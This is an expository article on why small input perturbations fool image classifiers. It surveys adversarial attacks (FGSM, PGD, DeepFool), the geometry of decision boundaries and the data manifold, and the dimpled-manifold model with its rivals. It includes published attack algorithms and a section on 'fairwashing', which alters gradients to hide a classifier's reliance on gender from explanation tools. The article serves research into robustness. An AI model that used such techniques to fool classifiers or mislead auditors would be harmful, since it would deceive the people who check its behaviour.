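# Why small input changes mislead deep networks: the dimpled-manifold model and its rivals

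## Adversarial examples, input gradients and the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model's answer becomes wrong while a person's would stay the same. The best-known cases are photographs. A deep neural network (a program with many layers of adjustable numbers, tuned on labelled examples) may classify a picture correctly, then classify it as an ostrich after changes to the pixels that are too faint to see. Researchers have known of this weakness since 2013 and still disagree about its cause. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose one explanation, the dimpled-manifold model, in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They observe that real images occupy a very thin part of the space of all possible pixel arrangements, and argue that networks are vulnerable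 in the directions that lead out of that part. Testing the model against its rivals requires a way to measure how far an input lies from the point where the answer changes, and a way to identify which directions lead away from the data.

### The discovery

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce it. They succeeded on every sample they tried. On MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, with black at 0 and white at 1) cut one small network's accuracy on its training images from 100% to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused the same network no errors, and noise of 0.3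 caused 5%, so the direction of a change mattered far more than its size.

The effect also carried over between networks. Szegedy and colleagues distorted test images to fool one network, enlarged the distortion to 0.1 per pixel, and tested the images on a second network trained on a separate half of the data. The second network misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size.

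A second group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), found the same weakness while studying computer security. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, the online copy of a 2013 paper, describes their attacks on filters that separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones. Linear filters almost always let a malicious file through after the attackers added 5 to 10 keywords to it. Neural networks held up better, but this is little reassurance, because their score was nearly flat over large regions and the search had no slope to follow.

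Biggio and colleagues noticed that their search tended to drift into regions that held no data, where training had done little to constrain the score. When they altered a handwritten "3" until a linear classifier labelled it a "7", the result barely resembled a 7. After they added a term that pulled the search towards genuine 7s, the altered image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

### Scores, margins and the distance to the boundary

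Write an input as a vector x of n numbers. MNIST images have n = 784. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, and ImageNet photographs at the usual resolution have 150,528. A classifier computes a score for every class and answers with the class that scores highest. Its margin at x is the lead of the chosen class c over a rival j:

m(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x)

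The decision boundary between the two classes is the set of inputs where this lead is zero. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points out that researchers use "margin" both for the gap in scores and for the distance from an input to the boundary. It is safer to use the word only for the score gap and treat the distance as a separate quantity.

What links the two is the input gradient, the vector of rates at which an output changes as each input coordinate changes. Call the gradient of the margin g. For a small step r,

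m(x + r) ≈ m(x) + g·r

and the boundary lies roughly where the right-hand side reaches zero. A step lowers the margin fastest when it points straight against g, and it then lowers it by ‖g‖, the length of the gradient, for every unit travelled. So the shortest way to the boundary has length

distance ≈ m(x) / ‖g‖

Suppose a digit classifier has a margin of 2 on some image, and each of the 784 entries of g has size 0.1. Then ‖g‖ = 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, and the boundary is about 2 / 2.8 = 0.71 away, or 0.026 per pixel. A random step of the same length typically changes the margin by only about 0.07, which is √784 = 28 times less, so the predicted digit stays the same. Szegedy and colleagues observed this difference between adversarial perturbations and random noise.

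Fragility depends only on the ratio of the margin to the gradient. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes both ten times larger but does not move the boundary. A steep gradient is therefore not evidence of fragility unless the margin is also known.

Distance here means L2 distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The other common measure, L-infinity, is the largest change to any single coordinate. Shifting every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 of the brightness range gives an L-infinity distance of 0.031 but an L2 distance of 1.74. For L-infinity, the first-order estimate divides the margin by the sum of the absolute values of g's entries instead of by the length of g.

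*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned the estimate into an algorithm. The algorithm computes the ratio for every other class, steps to the boundary that seems nearest, recalculates the gradients there, and repeats until the network's predicted class changes, usually in fewer than three rounds. On two ImageNet networks, the resulting perturbations had an L2 norm 0.2% to 0.3% that of the image.

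The recalculation is needed because the one-shot formula is usually inaccurate. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) compared the formula's distances with those to boundary points found by direct search, and the formula's were much too short except for inputs already within 0.01 of the boundary. Moving along the gradient's direction until the network's answer changed was considerably more accurate, so the formula is more useful for reasoning about the boundary than for measuring the distance to it.

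Wherever the decision boundary is smooth, the shortest adversarial perturbation meets it at exactly a right angle, as *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) notes. The direction of that perturbation therefore depends on how the boundary tilts near the data, and the dimpled-manifold model is a claim about that tilt.

### Projected gradient descent

Most experiments use a different attack, which fixes a maximum distance in advance and looks for the most damaging input within it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast one-step version. It moves every coordinate by the full allowed amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for many small steps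 instead. Their method, projected gradient descent or PGD, repeats

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))) ]

where L is the loss, α the step size, and Π the operation that moves the result back to the nearest point within the allowed distance of the original. The attack often starts from a random point inside that region. (The 2013 attack on PDF filters already had this shape: a gradient step, then a projection.) Mądry and colleagues allowed a change of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, in 40 steps of 0.01, and 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, in 7 or 20 steps of 2 levels. Even the one-step attack cut an ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4%.

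Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as a sign that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that isolated worse inputs might exist. A network that withstands PGD may therefore still have adversarial examples, so its accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its true robustness. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

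The L2 form is better for studying a perturbation's direction because it steps along the gradient itself. Taking signs makes the tiny gradient entries of background pixels as large in magnitude as those around the object. Shamir and colleagues point out that this changes the perturbation's direction and makes it look more like random noise. Their main experiments use L2.

### The data manifold

Changing the background colour of a photograph gives another plausible photograph, but changing its pixels at random gives static. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) uses this example to explain that natural images count as low-dimensional because only certain directions lead from one to another. The data manifold is the surface that those directions trace out, and real inputs are supposed to lie on or near it. If the input space has n dimensions and the manifold has k, each point on the manifold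 has k independent tangent directions, which run along it, and n − k independent normal directions, which are perpendicular to it. Any perturbation d splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part, and by Pythagoras the squares of their lengths add up to the square of the length of d.

Strictly speaking, "manifold" is the wrong word, as the same paper notes, because real data branch and vary in dimension from place to place, which a true manifold cannot do. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence that common image sets form several disconnected surfaces, roughly one per class, each with its own dimension. This matters little for an argument about directions at a single point, provided the data are close to flat near that point.

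The ambient dimension n can be found by counting coordinates, but the intrinsic dimension k has to be estimated from the data. Most methods use how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the radius around a point. Doubling the radius takes in about twice as many neighbours if the data lie on a curve, four times as many on a surface, and 2^k times as many in general. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied an estimator of this kind with 3 to 20 neighbours per point. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) used two such estimators and added local principal component analysis, which counts the directions in which a point's neighbours spread out appreciably.

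| Dataset | Ambient dimension | Neighbour distances (Pope and colleagues) | Neighbour distances (Haldar and colleagues) | Local principal components (Haldar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 13–15 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 28–32 | 9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | – | – |

These figures are uncertain, and even whether MNIST or CIFAR-10 has more dimensions depends on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) tested eight methods on pictures of a sculpted face that vary in only three ways, two for the camera and one for the light, and got estimates from 3.5 to 25.7. For the MNIST digit "1" alone, the estimates ranged from about 8 to 85. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports an estimate of about 97 for the whole of MNIST, based on a diffusion model (a network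 that generates images by removing noise).

Some of the errors have known causes. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, explain that methods based on distances tend to underestimate the dimension, while methods based on angles tend to overestimate it. Fine-grained noise pushes estimates up towards the ambient dimension, and variation in overall amplitude, such as differences in contrast between images, also distorts them. In their test, a leading method returned 22.8 for artificial data built with 70 dimensions. But Pope and colleagues got estimates close to ten when they tested their estimator on images from a generator with only ten free inputs.

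The uncertainty doesn't matter much here, because even at the highest estimate for MNIST, 97 dimensions, seven-eighths of all directions are normal to the data.

### Finding the tangent directions in practice

Nobody has an equation for the surface of natural images, so experiments approximate it, usually with an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The first compresses an image into a code of k numbers, and the second rebuilds the image from the code. The second network's possible outputs form a surface of at most k dimensions. To find tangent directions at an image, Shamir and colleagues encode it, slightly change the numbers in the code one at a time, and record how the rebuilt image changes. These k changes span the tangent space.

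An alternative that takes less computation is to use principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) estimates the distance from an input to the decision boundary by searching only along the leading components.

Both stand-ins require a choice of k. Shamir and colleagues used codes of 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet; the ImageNet figure is about eighty times the dimension that Pope and colleagues estimated. The images also lie off the stand-in surface. The average L2 distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, while the main attacks could move an image by at most 2, 0.5 and 2. (The mean squared errors listed beside these distances imply smaller gaps, about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9, which still exceed the attack limits for CIFAR-10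 and ImageNet.) So the method takes its tangent directions from a nearby reconstruction and applies them to the real image. That is reasonable if the surface bends little over such distances, which is hard to check.

### How far off the manifold a random direction points

The natural measure of how far a perturbation points away from the manifold is the norm ratio R, the perturbation's full length divided by the length of its on-manifold part. R is 1 for a perturbation along the surface and grows without limit as the perturbation approaches the perpendicular. By the first-order estimate, the boundary is m/‖g‖ away if the search can move in any direction and m/‖g_on‖ away if it is confined to tangent directions, where g_on is the on-manifold part of the gradient g. The ratio of the second distance to the first is ‖g‖/‖g_on‖, which is the norm ratio of the gradient.

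A large R looks like evidence that adversarial perturbations seek out the normal directions. Before drawing that conclusion one has to know what R would be by chance. Take a random vector whose n entries are independent draws from the same bell curve. No direction is special, so we can rotate the coordinates until the first k of them are the tangent directions. Each coordinate carries on average 1/n of the squared length, and the k tangent ones together carry k/n. The on-manifold part therefore has about √(k/n) of the full length, and

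R for a random direction ≈ √(n/k)

Shamir and colleagues give the same figure and call it an upper bound on the average ratio. The average is actually slightly higher, about 7.3 instead of 7 for MNIST with k = 16, but the difference is too small to matter. With their code sizes, the baseline is 7 for MNIST, 4.9 for CIFAR-10 and 6.5 for ImageNet. A random direction on MNIST therefore has about 2% of its squared length along the manifold and is at about 82 degrees to it.

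Almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface, so a nearly perpendicular perturbation is not by itself evidence about the network. The ratio expected by chance also depends on k, the dimension assumed for the surface. If CIFAR-10 has 26 dimensions rather than 128, chance alone gives a ratio of about 11, and a perturbation is unusually far off the manifold only if its ratio, measured against a 26-dimensional surface, is well above 11.

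## The dimpled-manifold model

Most directions leave the data manifold at nearly a right angle, so a perturbation can do so by chance. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel argue that chance is only part of the explanation. In their account, training bends the decision boundary until it lies almost flat along the data, so the shortest way across it leads off the manifold. They acknowledge that earlier geometric work had already found adversarial examples off the manifold and boundaries close to real images, and they add an explanation of how the boundary gets there.

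### A wall or a sheet

People usually picture a classifier as a curve that separates clusters of red and blue dots on a flat square, with one colour per class. Training is meant to place the curve as far as possible from the dots on either side. Moving a red dot towards the nearest blue cluster until it crosses the curve produces an adversarial example. Shamir and colleagues call this picture highly misleading. Clusters of real images lie far apart, so crossing from one to another should take a large, visible change, yet the changes that mislead networks are tiny.

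The example can be extended with a third coordinate, z, that the data do not use. The dots then lie in a chessboard pattern on a horizontal plane at z = 0.5, halfway up a cube. In the usual picture, the curve extends up and down to form vertical walls between the red and blue clusters. Shamir and colleagues claim that a trained network's boundary is instead like a horizontal sheet that stays close to the plane everywhere. Its dimples dip just below each red cluster and rise just above each blue one. The network classifies every point above the sheet as red and every point below it as blue.

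The walls and the sheet can cut the data plane along the same lines. The two classifiers then agree on every real input, so they have the same test accuracy. They differ only above and below the plane, where there are no real images.

The model makes two testable claims. The first is that training has two phases. In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the decision boundary moves very close to the data manifold. In the dimpling phase, which is usually slower, the boundary develops shallow bumps that put it on the correct side of the training examples. The second claim is that networks develop large gradients near the training examples, roughly perpendicular to the manifold.

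An earlier version of the paper also listed as a separate testable claim that the boundary passes very close to the manifold. Shamir and colleagues noted there that this is equivalent to the known fact that almost any natural image has an adversarial example nearby. Because the model has to explain this closeness, the closeness cannot also count as evidence for it. The evidence has to come from the course of training and the direction of the gradients.

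### Why training would flatten the boundary

The argument starts with a network that has random weights, so its boundary lies in a random position. Where the boundary is well above the data plane, all the dots are below it and the network labels them blue. Each mislabelled red dot produces a correction that pushes the boundary down, while the blue dots don't move it. Where the boundary starts below the plane, the network labels every dot red, and the blue dots push it up. In this clinging phase, both corrections move the boundary towards the data. In the dimpling phase that follows, the red dots keep pushing it down and the blue dots keep pushing it up until it passes on the correct side of each dot. Shamir and colleagues compare the boundary to a thin sheet of metal under many tiny hammer blows.

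The blue dots also push on the boundary. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), a standard choice for two classes, an example with margin m pushes with strength 1/(1 + e^m), where m is negative if the example is misclassified. A dot with a margin of −2 pushes with strength 0.88, and a dot with a margin of +2 pushes with strength 0.12. So the misclassified dots dominate, as the argument requires, but the others push weakly in the opposite direction.

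The argument also assumes that the boundary starts out roughly parallel to the data, since training would push a perpendicular boundary sideways. This assumption could easily fail in three dimensions, but a randomly oriented boundary is likely to satisfy it in thousands. The direction perpendicular to such a boundary is random, and in so many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold. The boundary is therefore nearly parallel to the data before training begins.

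Extra dimensions also remove conflicts between clusters. In a flat square, a simple curve that passes one cluster on one side may be badly placed for the next, and many different curves are about equally bad. With an extra dimension, the boundary can be a sheet that passes below one cluster and above its neighbour. Shamir and colleagues therefore suggest that the boundary has one best shape, which training reaches from different random starts.

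The sheet has to bend more sharply when the normal derivative, the rate at which the score changes with height, is small. To give a red dot a margin m, the boundary must pass below it by roughly m divided by that rate. A small rate therefore requires deep dimples, with the boundary swinging steeply between neighbouring dots of opposite classes, while shallow dimples are enough when the rate is large. Shamir and colleagues argue that shallow dimples make accuracy easier to gain, so training favours a large normal derivative, and that networks can produce one because they add up contributions from a huge number of inputs. They also suggest that a gently bent sheet forms broad dimples, which cover the gaps between training examples and might help the network classify new images correctly.

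### An example with two coordinates

Let the data lie on the line z = 0, and let the score be

s(x, z) = sin(πx) + cz

with red for a positive score and blue for a negative one. On the data, cz is zero, so the score is sin(πx) whatever the value of c. Points between x = 0 and x = 1 are red, those between 1 and 2 are blue, and so on. The boundary is the curve where the score vanishes:

z = −sin(πx) / c

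At x = 0.5, the middle of a red stretch, the score is 1. The boundary is 0.5 away along the data, at x = 0 or x = 1, and 1/c away straight down.

| c | Distance along the data | Distance straight down | Steepest tilt of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | never reached | 90° |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 72° |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 32° |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 9° |

With c = 0, the boundary is a row of vertical walls, as in the usual picture. As c grows, the walls tilt and join into a sheet that lies flatter along the data. At c = 20, the boundary is ten times closer to a data point in the z direction than along the data, and the dimples are only 0.05 deep. All these classifiers are equally accurate on the data.

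The input gradient at x = 0.5 is (0, c), exactly perpendicular to the data, and elsewhere it tilts slightly. At x = 0.25 with c = 20, it is (2.2, 20), which makes an angle of 84 degrees with the data line. Its component perpendicular to the data is about 9 times its component along the data. The gradient stays close to perpendicular when c is large relative to how fast the score changes along the data.

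The example also exposes a weakness in the argument from ease of training. Although a larger c makes the boundary gentler, the score along the data is sin(πx) for every c, so the network has to learn the same alternation between the classes. A gentler boundary does not mean a simpler function, and something else has to explain why training would arrive at c = 20 rather than c = 0. One candidate is the network's random starting weights. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that for data in a flat subspace, these weights alone can leave a large normal gradient after training.

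### What the model explains

If the normal derivative is large, adversarial examples have to be close to the original images. A network with a margin of 1 on its training images and a normal derivative of 20 will change its answer within 0.05 of those images, however far apart the classes are.

The model also explains how a network can separate classes that seem too finely intertwined to tell apart. Very close to any photograph of a cat is an image that the network labels guacamole, and very close to any photograph of guacamole is one that it labels cat. Shamir and colleagues answer that the real cats and the real guacamole all lie on the manifold, well separated. Below the cats is a vast region of pseudo-guacamole, which the network labels guacamole although nothing in it looks like guacamole, and above the guacamole is a region of pseudo-cats. With more than two classes, each pair has its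 own boundary, with its own "up" and "down" roughly perpendicular to those of the other pairs. CIFAR-10 images have enough dimensions for this, since there are 45 pairs of classes and, with a 128-dimensional manifold, 2,944 normal directions.

Recent measurements show that the boundary is close in many directions at once. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and for ordinarily trained networks the perturbations remained hard to see in all 50 directions. These results rule out the idea that adversarial examples sit in small isolated pockets.

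This result also goes beyond the simple picture of a sheet. A flat sheet is close in only one of a set of perpendicular directions, so nine flat sheets, one for each rival class, could account for at most nine. The boundary must therefore bend around the image in ways that a drawing with a single normal direction cannot show. The search also did not separate tangent from normal directions, so it confirms that the boundary is close but not why.

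Some classes are also nearer than others. Paiton and colleagues recorded which classes lay across these boundaries and computed the entropy of the mix, which is higher when the classes appear more evenly. For ordinarily trained networks, the entropy ranged from 1.01 around images of cars to 1.79 around images of trucks, whereas nine equally common classes would give at least 2.2. An attacker can usually reach any chosen class with a small change, but the nearest boundaries tend to belong to a few classes.

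Third, the model explains why perturbations don't look like the target class. A perturbation that makes a network classify a cat as guacamole does not make the picture green and mushy, because it moves the image at right angles to the direction in which real guacamole images lie. Shamir and colleagues treat the perturbation as a random perpendicular vector, whose entries each have a size of about 1/√n times its length, where n is the number of values in the image. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.5 therefore changes each value by about 0.009, or 2 brightness levels out of 255, which looks like faint static.

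This explains why the perturbation doesn't look like guacamole better than why it looks like static. The noise in well-known illustrations comes largely from the sign step in L-infinity attacks. Shamir and colleagues show that L2 perturbations follow the object's outline and spread around it in a halo. A random direction normal to the manifold would change the background as much as the object, so real perturbations cannot be random normal directions, even if they are nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

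Shamir and colleagues also guess that people are not fooled because human vision, which develops on natural images alone, learns the image manifold and in effect projects every input onto it. That projection would remove any perpendicular perturbation. They consider it a promising defence for networks too, but nobody can yet define the manifold precisely enough, and approximate versions remove only part of the perturbation. They also apply the model to the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and to an experiment in which networks learn from perturbed images with apparently wrong labels.

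### Watching the boundary during training

In two or three dimensions, one can draw the boundary after each pass through the training data (an epoch). Shamir and colleagues did this for a diagonal line of data in a plane and for a flat sheet of data in a cube. Their network had one hidden layer of 4,000 units and fixed random output weights, and they trained it for 200 epochs. In both cases the boundary moved very close to the data within the first few epochs, then developed gentle dimples that fitted the labels. By the end, the gradients at the data points were almost perpendicular to the line or sheet.

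These drawings are the most direct evidence for the model. The boundary starts visibly far from the data, so it has room to move closer. Chance is also a poor explanation for the perpendicular gradients, because a random direction has a norm ratio of only about 1.4 for a line in a plane and 1.2 for a plane in space.

They reveal less about the origin of the steep normal derivative. With 4,000 hidden units and output weights of order one, each slope of the untrained network is a sum of thousands of random terms and, by a rough estimate, is already around ten in every direction. Training may have created the steep slope in z or only failed to remove an initial one.

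Shamir and colleagues could not draw the boundary for real images, so they measured the average distance to it from CIFAR-10 test images while training a ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier. The distance fell rapidly in the first few epochs, then fluctuated without falling further. An earlier experiment with the ten classes merged into two gave a curve of the same shape. Shamir and colleagues interpret the fall as clinging and the level stretch as dimpling. As further support, they cite Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who found two phases of training in a small network by measuring information about the inputs and the labels. This evidence is at best an analogy, because it involves no distances.

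A difficulty for the model is that the decision boundary is already close to the inputs before training, as Shamir and colleagues themselves point out. High dimension alone is enough to cause this. The simplest random classifier labels an n-dimensional input x by the sign of w·x, where w is a random vector. The typical size of w·x is ‖w‖‖x‖/√n, and dividing by the length of the gradient, ‖w‖, gives a distance to the boundary of about ‖x‖/√n. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) show that this distance scales the same way, up to logarithmic factors, in deep networks with random weights and very wide layers. They also prove that an input can usually move a substantial fraction of ‖x‖ along any direction fixed in advance before its label changes, so an untrained network already tolerates random noise even though a small change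 in the worst direction can mislead it.

For ImageNet, 1/√n is 0.26%, and DeepFool's perturbations on trained ImageNet networks measured 0.2% to 0.3% of the image's length. The close match is partly luck, because the theory gives only the dependence on n, not the constant. But it suggests that trained and random networks are fragile on a broadly similar scale. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves a related result for many standard architectures: before training, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries grows as √n. For a given margin, the estimated L-infinity distance to the boundary therefore shrinks as images get larger.

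De Palma and colleagues also compared distances to the decision boundary in random and trained networks. The distances were very similar on MNIST, but training reduced them by a factor of about three on CIFAR-10. If that reduction comes from the boundary clinging to the image manifold, clinging accounts for a modest part of the fragility on CIFAR-10 and almost none on MNIST.

Independent measurements by Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) complicate matters further. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, they used DeepFool to track the distance from 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images to the decision boundary during training. Their graphs cover MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. The distance jumped after one epoch, then declined, and it kept declining late in training,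 when the error rates were barely changing.

So the boundary first moved away from the data and then approached it, and on these datasets the approach did not level off. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. In the two-class experiment, Shamir and colleagues measured the distance at the end of each epoch, so their curve would start near the peak that Mickisch and colleagues found and miss the rise before it. Even so, a fall from that peak is weaker evidence than a fall from the starting position, because part of it only returns the boundary to where it began.

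Mickisch and colleagues propose a different cause for some of the decline. The loss penalises mistakes, so training pushes the boundary towards misclassified images. When the boundary passes one, that image is classified correctly but lies very close to the boundary. This could happen as easily with walls as with a sheet, since an average distance does not measure direction. Their data also count against a prediction in the earlier version of the dimpled-manifold paper, that all images in a class should be about equally far from the boundary. Misclassified images were considerably closer than correct ones, and the distances of the correct ones were more spread out.

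One reply to the objection about the starting distance comes from Melamed and colleagues, who point out that what holds for random networks may not hold for trained ones. On the usual picture, training should have moved the boundary well away from the images as the network grew more confident. It did not, so after the first epoch, at least, the gradients must have grown at least as fast as the margins. The curves therefore support the claim that ordinary training leaves the boundary close to the data. They give much less support to the claim that training brings it there, which rests mainly on the drawings in two and three dimensions.

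### Attacks that carry over between networks

Shamir and colleagues list one main unsolved problem: why a perturbation made for one network so often misleads another with a different design, starting weights or training set. They hope the shape of the image manifold, which is the same for all networks, will help explain it.

In the example with two coordinates, replacing the score sin(πx) + 20z with sin(πx) − 20z gives a classifier with the same answers on all the data and a boundary just as close to it, but the boundary now passes above the red points instead of below them. Moving a red point down by 0.1 turns it blue for the first classifier and makes the second more confident that it is red. With thousands of normal directions available, two networks could also have steep slopes in unrelated directions, and a perturbation made for one would then do almost nothing to the other. A common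 manifold explains why both boundaries are close to the data, but for attacks to transfer as often as they do, the networks' scores must also rise in similar directions off the manifold.

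## What training leaves undetermined outside the data

The dimpled-manifold model requires a steep slope perpendicular to the data, and correct labels alone do not guarantee one. In the example with the score sin(πx) + cz, every value of c gives the same answers on the data. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved in general that the data leave this slope undetermined. They were studying maps that show which pixels or features a classifier relied on, many of which are computed from the input gradient.

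### Same values, different gradients

Anders and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any smooth function on a smooth surface, flat or curved, can be extended to a smooth function on the whole input space with any chosen derivatives perpendicular to the surface. If the data lie on the surface, training loss and test accuracy depend only on the function's values there, so they don't constrain the perpendicular derivatives.

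If the data are flat, so that every input satisfies a·x = b, then adding λ(a·x − b) to the score changes nothing on the data but adds λa to the gradient. Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds a third feature, tax, which is always 0.4 times income. Since 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, adding 1,000 times this quantity to the score leaves every decision unchanged. However, the gradient changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), which makes gender look irrelevant.

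The same trick makes the classifier fragile. A man with an income of 1 and a tax of 0.4 scores 1. If someone enters his tax as 0.401, his score drops to 0.

Neural networks are flexible enough to use this freedom. Anders and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers to reproduce the originals' outputs while matching an arbitrary target map. The copies succeeded at both tasks, on test images as well as training images.

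But the theorem allows a normal derivative of zero as well as a steep one, so it shows only that fragility is compatible with perfect accuracy. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) make this reservation about a similar theorem for the internal activations of language models in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, noting that regularisation and the network's capacity also affect what happens off the surface. The freedom still mattered in their tests, where a small adjustment to a model erased concepts from the readings of a gradient-based tool for interpreting its activations, without changing the model's outputs. To find out which normal derivatives ordinary training produces, one has to track how the weights change during training.

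### Weights that receive no training signal

Melamed and colleagues did this for a network with one hidden layer of m units. Each unit is a ReLU, which passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The score is

N(x) = Σ u_i · max(0, w_i·x), summed over i = 1, …, m

Each weight vector w_i has d entries, one per input coordinate, drawn at random with variance 1/d before training. The output weights u_i are set at random to +1/√m or −1/√m, and training does not change them. All the data lie in a flat subspace through the origin, and the space perpendicular to it has ℓ dimensions.

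When gradient descent processes an example x, it changes w_i by a multiple of x. The multiple depends on the label, the score and u_i, and it is zero if the unit is inactive. Since the training inputs have no component outside the subspace, these changes have none either. The part of each w_i outside the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value however long training lasts. It doesn't affect the network's output on any real input, because its dot product with that input is zero.

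It does affect the gradient. At a data point, the gradient is the sum of u_i w_i over the active units. The outside part of each w_i has ℓ random entries with variance 1/d, hence a squared length of about ℓ/d, and the factor u_i divides this by m. If k units are active, their k random vectors add up to a squared length of about kℓ/(md). Training cannot select units whose outside parts cancel, because only the inside parts determine which units are active. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), Melamed and colleagues prove,

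length of the normal gradient ≥ √(kℓ / 2md)

Here k is the number of active units, not the dimension of the manifold as in earlier formulas. If half the units are active and nine tenths of the directions lie off the subspace, the bound is √(0.5 × 0.9 / 2) = 0.47, and the typical value is about 0.67.

Whether 0.47 is steep depends on the margin and on the size of the inputs. An input with 150,528 coordinates of size about 1, like an ImageNet photograph, has a length of 388. Suppose its margin is 5, where the slope of the logistic loss has a magnitude below 0.01 and training has nearly stopped. The first-order estimate then puts the boundary at most 5 / 0.47 = 10.6 away, or 2.7% of the input's length. This distance is small, but it is about ten times the size of the perturbations that DeepFool found on trained ImageNet networks. For an input with 784 coordinates, the same calculation gives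 38%, which would be plainly visible. The mechanism is real, but at these sizes it produces less fragility than actual networks have.

It also helps to explain the two- and three-dimensional drawings of Shamir and colleagues, whose network had the same design. When the data plane passes through the origin, training cannot change any unit's weight in the direction perpendicular to the plane. The boundary's height above the plane is roughly the score on the data divided by the score's slope in that direction. Training can still change the score, so it can bring the boundary close to the data without making the slope steeper.

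### One direction for every input

The gradient predicts the change in score only for very small steps, because a longer step can switch units on or off. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perturbation v explicitly, by adding up the outside parts of all units with negative output weights and subtracting those of units with positive output weights. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a step along v changes the input to each unit mainly through that unit's own contribution to v. The step raises the input to units with negative output weights and lowers the input to units with positive ones, and both effects reduce the score.

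Since v has no component in the subspace, the same direction works for every data point, and only the required length differs. A step along v turns positive classifications negative, and a step in the opposite direction does the reverse. Unlike the gradient, which includes only the active units, v also includes the inactive ones. They are included to guarantee that no inactive positive unit switches on along the way.

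The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). This limits the network to three hidden units when the input has 784 coordinates, and to about 200 when it has 150,528. The bound on the length is also loose. If a quarter of the units are active and have output weights that oppose the current label, the bound is about 48 times the score, whereas the first-order estimate is about twice the score. Melamed and colleagues regard the condition on ℓ as a limitation of their technique, and the argument gives no reason to expect wider networks to behave differently.

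### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If the steep slope is left over from the random start, smaller starting weights can reduce it. When the starting entries have standard deviation β, the normal gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m), again with high probability. The usual β of 1/√d gives 0.95 in the example above. With β = 1/(d√2), the gradient is at most 1/√d, or 0.036 for 784 coordinates.

The other remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Inside the subspace the training signal makes up for the loss, but outside it nothing does. After T steps with step size η and decay strength λ, the outside parts have shrunk by a factor of

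(1 − ηλ)^T

With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and T = 100,000, the factor (1 − ηλ)^T is 0.99995^100,000, or about 0.007. The bound of 0.95 falls to 0.006, and an input with a margin of 5 would need a normal perturbation of roughly 800, twice the length of the ImageNet photograph. Step sizes usually fall during training, which weakens the effect. If η drops tenfold halfway through training and tenfold again three-quarters of the way through, the factor is 0.07.

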